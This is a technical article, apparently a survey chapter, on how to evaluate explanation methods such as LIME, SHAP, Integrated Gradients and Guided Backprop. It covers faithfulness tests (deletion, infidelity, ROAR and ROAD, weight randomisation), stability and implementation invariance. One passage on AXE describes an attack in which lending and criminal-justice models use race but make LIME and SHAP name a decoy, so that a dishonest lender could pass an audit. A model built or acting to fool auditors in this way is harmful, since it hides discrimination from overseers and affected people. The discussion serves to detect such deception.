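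The properties have a broader basis than the process. Eight of the nine match entries in the Co-12 list, which Nauta and colleagues drew from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good. They then used Co-12 to sort the evaluations in the 361 papers they reviewed.

| Group | Co-12 property | Key idea | In Beckh and colleagues' process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Nothing but the truth | User-independent (faithfulness) |
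| Content | Completeness | The whole truth | User-independent |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs, identical explanations | User-independent (repeatability) |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs, similar explanations | User-independent |
| Content | Contrastivity | Answers to "why not?" or "what if?" | User-independent |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Concepts that people can understand | Not listed |
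| Presentation | Compactness | Less is more | User-dependent |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and organisation of the explanation | Not listed |
| Presentation | Confidence | A measure of certainty | User-independent |
| User | Context | Relevance to the user's needs | The first step, not a property |
| User | Coherence | Agreement with what users know and believe | User-dependent (plausibility) |
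| User | Controllability | Users can influence the explanation | Not listed |

The ninth property, usability, has no direct counterpart. Controllability is missing, although Nauta and colleagues count it as desirable and the slider provides it. Beckh and colleagues' example shows how controllability can do harm.

Nauta and colleagues recommend choosing metrics that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. But of the 181 papers that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively, 129 measured one or two properties, and only 3 measured more than four.

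Dembinsky and colleagues started from the metrics. They reviewed 1,459 papers, found 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They then related each group to one or more of seven desiderata, their term for properties. These are fidelity (faithfulness), plausibility, continuity, consistency, parsimony (close to compactness), coverage (whether the method can explain every case) and efficiency (how fast and how widely it works). Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly and 12 measure plausibility, but only two measure consistency. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute some of this imbalance to how easy each property is to measure, since speed can simply be timed but fidelity has no generally accepted measure.

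They leave out controllability, composition and context because these concern presentation or particular users, and a formula can't measure them well. They also merge correctness and completeness into fidelity. They argue that omitting an important feature misrepresents the model, just as including an irrelevant one does. On this view, dropping "fair" makes the explanation less faithful, not just less complete. Merging the two properties makes an omission harder to excuse, but it also hides which kind of error occurred, which matters more to some users than others.

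Dembinsky and colleagues also rank their desiderata, with the caveat that the order depends on the use:

1. Fidelity comes first, because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary.
2. Consistency and continuity come next, because without them explanations could change for reasons unrelated to the model.
3. Parsimony and plausibility follow, since they help people understand an explanation but don't show that it is reliable.
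4. Coverage and efficiency are a bonus.

This broadly agrees with Beckh and colleagues' order, and it gives engineers who can't run every check some idea of where to start. Which checks they can run also depends on their access to the model. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 26 need only the explanation, the input and what the evaluator can observe of the model. Seven require changing the input, six require changing the model, and two require specially built data or models. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend the last two kinds mainly to researchers who want to judge a method in general. Only the first two kinds can evaluate explanations in the setting where people will use them.

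Subhash and colleagues give the shortest list. They collected the formulas researchers had used to define properties, rewrote them in one notation, and grouped nearly all of them under four headings: robustness (mostly continuity), faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. They also say that plausibility is not really a property of explanations. A faithfulness test should detect an implausible explanation that is wrong about the model, and an implausible explanation that correctly describes a faulty model is working as intended.

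As an argument about judging explanation methods, this is hard to answer, and Beckh and colleagues accept most of it when they say that a plausibility check on a trustworthy explanation is informative only about the model. The check is still worth running because users' surprise can help find faults in the model, but the result shouldn't count for or against the explanation method.

### One word for several properties

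Researchers use the same words for different things, which makes the lists harder to compare. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues point out that under some definitions of "consistency", different models trained on the same data should have similar explanations. Suppose "delicious" and "food" always appeared together in the training reviews, and a second restaurant model learned to add 2 for "food" instead of "delicious". Both models score the review 2.5, but their correct explanations differ, so an explanation method that described both models correctly would fail by that standard.

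The Co-12 definition requires matching explanations only from models that agree on every input. The two models would disagree about a review that said "the food was cold", so the definition does not penalise the method. Dembinsky and colleagues' own definition is narrower still, and covers only repeated explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Subhash and colleagues note that the paper that introduced SHAP uses "consistency" in yet another way. There it means that if removing a feature lowers one model's output more than another's, the feature should get a larger attribution in the first model.

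"Completeness" has a similar problem. In the Co-12 list, it can mean either how much of the model's internal workings an explanation describes or how well it accounts for the model's output. For feature attributions, some researchers use the word for an exact condition. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline input, such as a review with no scoring words:

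a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ = f(x) − f(x₀).

The restaurant model outputs 0 for such a baseline review, so the attributions must sum to 2.5. Explanation A meets this condition, but so does (1, 2, -0.5), which swaps the values of "delicious" and "fair". An evaluator could correctly report that this second explanation is complete, but the report would mislead a reader who had the Co-12 definition in mind.

Researchers also use different words for the same property. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) found that the name often depends on how people measure the property. For example, the number of instances that the same causes could explain was called "representativeness" in evaluations without users and "general and probable" in user studies. The description of a property test therefore needs to include the formula or procedure as well as the property's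 name.

### Matching the properties to the purpose

Subhash and colleagues compare two people who need explanations. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan. The explanation should contain no false positives, i.e. features that make no difference, because the applicant may spend months improving one of them for nothing. It should also be reasonably short. A scientist studying a model that predicts how proteins interact can tolerate false positives, since they can use their knowledge of the field to weed them out. But a false negative, meaning an important feature that the explanation omits, could make the scientist miss a discovery. The scientist may also be willing to read a much longer explanation.

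The applicant and the scientist both want faithful explanations, but they need different tests. For the applicant, the evaluator should check whether changing each listed feature changes the decision. For the scientist, it is more important to check whether the listed features are enough to reproduce the prediction, since a failure to do so would suggest that the explanation is missing something. A metric that combines the two kinds of error in one score could rank two methods in the wrong order for either person.

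*Improving Explanations* (2026) argues that the properties of a good explanation depend on the user and the context, and that an explanation's intended readers should evaluate its quality. That is reasonable for compactness and usability, but loan applicants can't tell whether an explanation of a decision is faithful to the model. In Beckh and colleagues' process, the intended readers are interviewed at the start, and their needs help determine what the engineers test. They judge the explanation only after it has passed the checks against the model.

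## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Faithfulness is hard to test because the evaluator seldom knows the right explanation. The evaluator can instead change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies, or change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. Both methods also change things the evaluator did not mean to change, and most of the debate about these tests concerns those side effects.

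### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features from an input one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. The evaluator averages the recorded outputs, or measures the area under the curve they form, and a lower number is better.

The restaurant model scores the example review 2.5. Explanation A, (2, 1, -0.5), ranks "delicious" first, then "fair", then "somewhat". Explanation B, (1, 2, 0), puts "fair" first.

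| Words removed | Output, in A's order | Output, in B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.875 |

A does better because its first deletion lowers the score more. An insertion test starts with none of the three words and adds them back in order of importance, so a higher mean is better. A's scores are 0, 2, 3 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.875, and B's are 0, 1, 3 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.625. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which with these means would give A 1.25 and B 0.75.

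These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Deleting the three words in a random order gives a mean of 1.25 on average, so B does comfortably better than chance even though it is wrong about every word. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which uses the 2018 versions of the tests by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, the well-known methods SHAP and MAPLE had worse average insertion scores than random attributions.

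Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the prediction after removing the top few features, and sufficiency as the drop after removing everything else. With one top word, A has a comprehensiveness of 2 and a sufficiency of 0.5, because the review still scores 2 with "delicious" alone. B has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 1.5. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so A does better on both. The loan applicant in the previous section needs something like comprehensiveness, and the scientist needs something like sufficiency.

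For large language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes tokens (words or pieces of words) in 20 steps of 5%. It records how likely the model's answer is to change, rather than how far the probability falls. A higher deletion score is therefore better, so readers need to know what each curve shows before comparing results from two papers.

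All of these tests depend only on the order of the attributions. An explanation that gave the three words attributions of 200, 3 and -40 would get the same score as A.

### Checking the sizes of the attributions

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that takes the sizes into account. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that actually happens:

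infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here f is the model, x is the input and Φ is the list of attributions. I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input, and E is the average over many such changes. If x has a 1 for each word that is present, removing a word means subtracting 1 at its position. I · Φ is then the sum of the removed words' attributions, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop in the model's score.

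Suppose the evaluator removes one of the three words at random. Under explanation B, removing "delicious" should lower the score by 1 but lowers it by 2, so the squared gap is 1. Removing "fair" should lower it by 2 but lowers it by 1, so the squared gap is again 1. Removing "somewhat" should change nothing but raises the score by 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.25. Explanation B's infidelity is the average of these gaps, 0.75. Explanation A predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0.

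The result depends heavily on which changes the evaluator tries. If they always remove all three words together, the explanation (1, 2, -0.5) also has an infidelity of 0, because its attributions add up to 2.5. Yeh and colleagues prove that, with a single fixed change of this kind, minimising infidelity amounts to satisfying the completeness condition from the previous section.

Yeh and colleagues also show that several existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for a particular kind of change. For tiny changes to one feature, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is occlusion, which records the effect of each such change. For removing random groups of features, with suitable weights, it is Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength because one formula covers many methods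 and can suggest new ones.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make a similar observation about a wide class of metrics and treat it as a defect. If each metric has a method that is optimal for it by construction, the choice of metric largely determines which method scores best. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives an example from language models. Value Zeroing, which measures what happens when features are set to zero, should in theory do best on a deletion test that tracks the prediction's probability.

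An infidelity score measures how well the attributions predict the effect of one kind of change to the input. Evaluators can partly address this limitation by choosing a kind of change that matters to the person using the explanation. If a loan applicant can alter only one thing at a time, for example, the evaluator should change single features. The score is misleading when an evaluator chooses the changes out of habit and reports the result as faithfulness in general.

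### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Deleting "delicious" from the review leaves "The food was and the price somewhat fair". The broken grammar doesn't affect the restaurant model's output, because the model only adds up word values. A neural network that learned from whole sentences may react to the broken grammar as well as to the lost praise. Covering parts of an image with grey patches causes the same problem. When the output falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lost information it was using or behaved erratically because the input was so strange.

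Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The network classified 76.68% of the intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, which reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, so the original network must have failed largely because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

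The results also depend on what the evaluator puts in place of a removed pixel, such as black, grey, noise or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with this choice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* therefore reports results with two kinds of filling. This shows how sensitive the results are to the filling, but not which results to trust.

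### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the unfamiliarity by training again. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
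3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, five times over, to average out chance differences.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the matching test set. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tried ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer. It used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features at the top. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

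Hooker and colleagues tested three popular methods on photographs: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network). On three image collections, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random, and often less. The methods also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants did far better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

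Hooker and colleagues acknowledge an obvious drawback of ROAR, which is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the explanation method was applied to. They reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information. If other pixels carried it, accuracy should drop sharply once all of those are removed as well.

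This reply works better in one direction than the other. Suppose again that "delicious" and "food" always appear together in the training reviews. The restaurant model uses only "delicious", so a faithful explanation assigns no importance to "food". After the evaluator deletes "delicious" everywhere, a new model can learn to use "food" and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give the explanation a poor score even though it is right about the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly objects that ROAR measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset more than whether it explains one particular model. A scientist studying the data may want to know the former, but it does not establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

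### Better filling-in

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple case in which a model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR removes it. But the hole is where the object was, so the new network can still answer correctly, and the good explanation gets a bad score.

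To find out how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the holes. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A ROAR score on such data may therefore depend very little on the pixels that remain.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in removed pixels so that they are harder to detect. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise recognise the filled-in pixels as exact averages of their neighbours. Rong and colleagues trained a network to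 spot replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour but was much less accurate when they were filled by ROAD.

The new filling made the scores more consistent. An evaluator can remove the most important pixels first, where a larger drop is better, or the least important first, where a smaller drop is better. The results should rank the methods similarly under both orders. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was -0.01, which is almost no agreement. One version of SmoothGrad came last among four methods in one order and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

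Retraining also became largely unnecessary. With the new filling, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Evaluating one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the network that the explanation is about, which answers the main objection to ROAR for images. The filling doesn't suit text, because it relies on neighbouring pixels usually being alike, and a missing word can't be estimated by averaging the words on either side.

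In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another bias in both tests by blurring the heatmaps. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, and a second kind of smoothing had almost the same effect. Blurring a finished heatmap does not use the model, so it cannot add information about the model. It should not systematically improve the scores if the tests measured only how much a heatmap reveals about the model.

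The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% of the time when they removed one solid rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model, but the rectangle hides whole parts of a bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels from which the network can infer what is missing.

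This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' lead may come from removing compact regions. A fairer baseline would be random patches about as clumped as the method's heatmaps. Song and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to report how smooth the heatmaps are along with the score.

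Even with a perfect filling, deletion and insertion would be limited in what they can show. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that both tests concern only the relation between input and output, not the computation in between. Two models that give the same outputs through different computations would get identical scores.

### Scrambling the model

Randomisation tests keep the input fixed and remove what the model has learned. An explanation that describes what the model had learned should then change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two versions of the test.

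The weight test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new heatmap with the original after each step. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network on them until it has memorised more than 95%. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. The test then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

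For the restaurant model, the weight test might change the value of "delicious" to -1, "fair" to 0.5 and "somewhat" to 3. A method that reads off the model's values would return (-1, 0.5, 3). A method that highlights words of praise whatever the model does would still return (1, 2, 0) and fail.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The results divided the methods as follows:

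| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The heatmap changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM | The heatmap changes | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change, even with every layer random | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | The signs change at once, but the outline of the object remains | Mixed |

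GradCAM uses gradients to find which regions matter in one of the network's last layers, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that result by Guided Backprop. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues compared Guided Backprop heatmaps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and for the same network with random weights. The two heatmaps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not use them to check what the network had learned.

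The mixed results depend on how the evaluator compares two heatmaps. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after scrambling fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Unrelated heatmaps also have a correlation of about zero. In a calibration run, the correlation between gradient heatmaps and pure noise was less than 0.001 in absolute value. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only how strongly each pixel stood out, much of the similarity remained. A person could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had become random. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible even if the gradient is noise.

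The choice of measure can affect verdicts in other ways. GradCAM's heatmaps scored high on SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look, close to the scores of the two failing methods.

### The resemblance to edge detection

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heatmaps and found them strikingly similar. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and its variants, the methods that failed the faithfulness tests, were the most similar. Edges often fall on the parts of an object that people consider important, so an observer can easily mistake the edges in a heatmap for the model's reasons.

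Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network. It slides a filter of three by three pixels over the image, keeps only the positive results and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby results were positive. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, and the heatmap is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap. This happens even if the filter is random. They only suggest that the same mechanism may operate in larger networks.

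### What a pass or a failure is worth

Passing a randomisation test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that read the restaurant model's values correctly but always swapped "delicious" and "fair" would pass, because it would give a new explanation whenever the values changed, but its explanations would be wrong nearly every time. A method that returned random numbers would also pass.

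Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger version of the second point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When the evaluator compares heatmaps with SSIM, pixel-by-pixel noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which could explain part of their high scores. An evaluator who ranks methods by how much their heatmaps change may therefore be favoring noisy heatmaps.

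Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely, because scrambling layers changes the model only in part. Scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the top layers do, so a correct heatmap leaves it blank before and after the scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When they scrambled single layers of one such network, the scores it gave to the 1,000 categories remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

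The researchers began looking into this because the two families of tests disagreed. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it up at each layer, do poorly in tests that scramble the model's weights. But on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test that replaced the top-ranked regions with blurred copies. Some of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a reason to question a test that ranks it low. They also admit that their deletion test alters images in ways that affect the result. However, their argument about noise doesn't depend on which methods benefit from it.

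They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the model at all, but that evaluators shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that an evaluator could repair the test by ignoring features to which the unscrambled layers don't respond, or by subtracting the part of the explanation that travels through skip connections. Either repair would have to suit the network's design, so the test would lose its main advantage, that anyone can run it on any model.

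Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may produce similar heatmaps before and after scrambling, and so fail the test, without ignoring the model. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, and most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle, so even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, they placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant picture when the network was trained, but highlighted the two pictures alike when it was untrained.

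So Guided Backprop does depend on the model to some extent, contrary to what the original results suggested. Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example heatmaps, which are weak evidence of how often it holds. On ordinary photographs, a user of the method still couldn't tell a trained network from a random one. Their result also weakens the test as a way to choose between methods. If nearly every method passes on a suitable task, passing gives little reason to prefer one, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the condition may be too weak to separate the methods now in use.

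The results of sanity checks for saliency maps on images may not hold for other kinds of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text and found that the conclusions from images did not transfer directly.

Researchers still use the weight test despite these criticisms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model designed to be easier to interpret, scrambles its weights layer by layer, and reports low similarity between the heatmaps before and after. This use is reasonable because it checks a single method for a gross fault and doesn't try to rank methods.

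### Testing without altered inputs or models

Rawal and colleagues suggest avoiding alterations altogether. Their method, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict what the model does with real data. It handles tables of data and models that answer yes or no, and works as follows:

1. Take the few features that the explanation of an input ranks highest.
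2. Find the real data points that are most like the input on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for those neighbours to guess its prediction for the input.
4. Repeat this for every input, and report how often the guess is right.

The paper's example is a model that has two features and uses only the first. If an explanation names the first feature, nearly all the neighbours of an input get the same prediction as the input, and AXE gives a score close to 1. If it names the second, the neighbours get a mixture of yes and no predictions, and the score is about 0.5.

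The advantage is clearest when somebody is trying to deceive the evaluator. Rawal and colleagues used a known attack on models for lending and criminal justice. The attacked models base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race, but cause LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature instead. This works because LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, and the model can behave differently on those than on data from real people. Metrics that alter inputs have the same weakness.

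The researchers compared explanations that named the protected attribute with explanations that named a decoy, across ten combinations of model and dataset. AXE scored the honest explanations higher in all ten. A metric that alters the most important features and looks for a large change in the output did so in seven, and one that alters the least important features and looks for a small change did so in three. The objection about unfamiliar inputs matters in practice in this setting, because a dishonest lender could exploit this weakness to pass an audit.

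However, AXE measures whether a feature *predicts* the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. If "food" appears in exactly the same reviews as "delicious", an explanation that names "food" gets the same AXE score as one that names "delicious", although the restaurant model gives "food" a value of 0. A deletion test would tell the two words apart, but only by running the model on a review that nobody would write. In the attacked models, the decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77, whereas a useless feature should score about 0.5 if the model's answers are evenly split.

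AXE also ignores the signs of the attributions and uses their sizes only to rank the features. Rawal and colleagues defend the focus on prediction by citing user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people anticipate what a model would do. That is a good reason to want predictive explanations, but an auditor who must establish that a lender's model uses race, rather than something correlated with it, still has to change race while holding the correlated feature fixed, or work with a model whose inner workings are known.

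## Testing whether explanations are stable and repeatable

A method can earn a good average score for faithfulness and still give a different explanation each time someone runs it. Evaluators test repeatability by rerunning a method on the same input or by comparing its explanations of two models that compute the same function. They test continuity by comparing its explanations of two similar inputs. If a rerun changes the explanation, the method is responsible, because the model and the input stayed the same. But an explanation that changes after a small change to the input may be right, because the model may treat the two inputs differently.

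### Running a method again

LIME's explanations vary between runs because it fits a simple model, limited to a few features, to randomly generated data points. Each run generates new points, so the attributions shift, and features of similar importance can swap ranks or drop out.

SHAP estimates what the model would predict without certain features by replacing their values with those from a sample of other data points (the background). A different background gives different attributions. An exact calculation also has to cover every combination of the other features, which means 512 combinations per feature for a model with ten features and over 500,000 for one with twenty. Sampled versions of SHAP therefore try only some of them.

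Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a model trained on breast-cancer data, with 1,000 artificial points each time. Each explanation named five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order changed. Their method, S-LIME, checks whether the feature LIME is about to choose leads the runner-up by enough that a new sample would probably give the same choice. If the lead is too small, S-LIME generates more points. It needs an upper limit on the number of points because two equally important features would otherwise keep it running indefinitely.

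Evaluators usually measure this variation by comparing every pair of runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) averages the share of features that each pair has in common. If two runs each pick five features and share four, the pair scores 80%. The paper's second index compares each feature's coefficients across runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead averages the correlation between each pair's rankings.

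The choice of measure can hide instability. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with SHAP, using a new background of 100 rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. Yet the straight-line distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded the researchers' baseline for random attributions. Small shifts can reorder attributions that are close in size, which matters because people usually read an explanation as a ranked list. The instability also affected predictions made with more than 90% confidence.

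Explanations sometimes differ between runs because too few samples were used. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed ten explanations of each input with KernelSHAP, a sampled version of SHAP. On data with 30 features, they first used 25 samples, the default in the software library Captum. The average distance between two runs was about 83,000, probably because 25 samples cannot determine 30 attributions. It fell to 0.45 with 50 samples and to 0.21 with 125. Models trained on the same data needed different numbers of samples, so Müller and colleagues recommend choosing the number separately for each model.

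*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reports how many of the top features have an order that a user can rely on, which is more practical than a single average. It does this by running a method 50 times on an input and checking how much the features' attributions overlap across runs. On two of the paper's four datasets, SHAP's attributions were almost identical in every run, and SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. Hwang and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with these, drew a new background for every run, while Conti and colleagues seem to have kept theirs fixed. A report of SHAP's repeatability therefore needs to state what changed between runs.

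### Two models that compute the same function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, a method must give them the same attributions, however differently the networks are built. They illustrate it with two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

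g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 from x₁ before or after replacing a negative value with 0. The order could affect the output only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks return 0. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1.

Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, gives both networks the attributions (1.5, -0.5). DeepLIFT, which traces the output's change from a baseline back through the network, gives them different attributions. In f, the quantity inside the outer brackets rises from -1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and -1 to get (1.5, -0.5). In g, the inner quantity and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and -1 unchanged. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the discrepancy.

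One such counterexample proves, without any sampling, that a method lacks the property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that have it, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't. Methods that use only a model's outputs have it automatically, apart from any variation between runs.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a related test for trained networks, the constant-shift test:

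1. Train a network on pictures of digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
2. Subtract 1 from every pixel, so that the values run from -1 to 0.
3. Copy the network and adjust the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. If a unit computes w · x + b and the shift is m, its new constant is b − w · m.
4. Compare the heatmaps for the original pictures and network with those for the shifted pictures and adjusted network.

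The two networks have the same gradients and give the same output for each picture. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop produced identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient × input did not. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 has an attribution of 1, but after the shift its value is -0.5 and its attribution is -1. LRP heatmaps also differed between the networks. Integrated Gradients heatmaps differed with a baseline of zeros but matched when the baseline was the darkest value in the data.

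Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift intended to make a drawing of a cat appear in the heatmap for a digit. The shift worked on gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but not on PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary.

Integrated Gradients fails this test more because of its baseline than because of the method itself. With a baseline of zero, the method compares the digit with a black image in the original pictures and a white image in the shifted ones. Shifting the baseline along with the pictures would make the heatmaps identical. The test is still useful because many users accept a default baseline without considering what it means for their data. But passing it is weak evidence of quality, since Guided Backprop passes even though scrambling the network's weights barely changes its heatmaps.

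### Equally accurate models that work differently

Two models can be equally accurate but compute different functions. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with naming this the Rashomon effect. Breiman had already noticed that such models can rely on different features.

Müller and Beckh, who had proposed the evaluation process with Rüping, studied the effect with several colleagues. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles. The networks for each dataset differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, and these gave nearly indistinguishable outputs. They also used enough samples to keep variation between runs small. Even so, the networks' attributions often differed widely, especially in which features ranked highest.

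Models that rely on different features need different explanations, as the "delicious" and "food" versions of the restaurant model did, so these differences aren't a fault in the explanation methods. The differences matter more to people who use explanations to learn about the world. A scientist who explains one accurate model has found one way to predict the data, and there may be many others. A company that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may also have to give its customers very different explanations.

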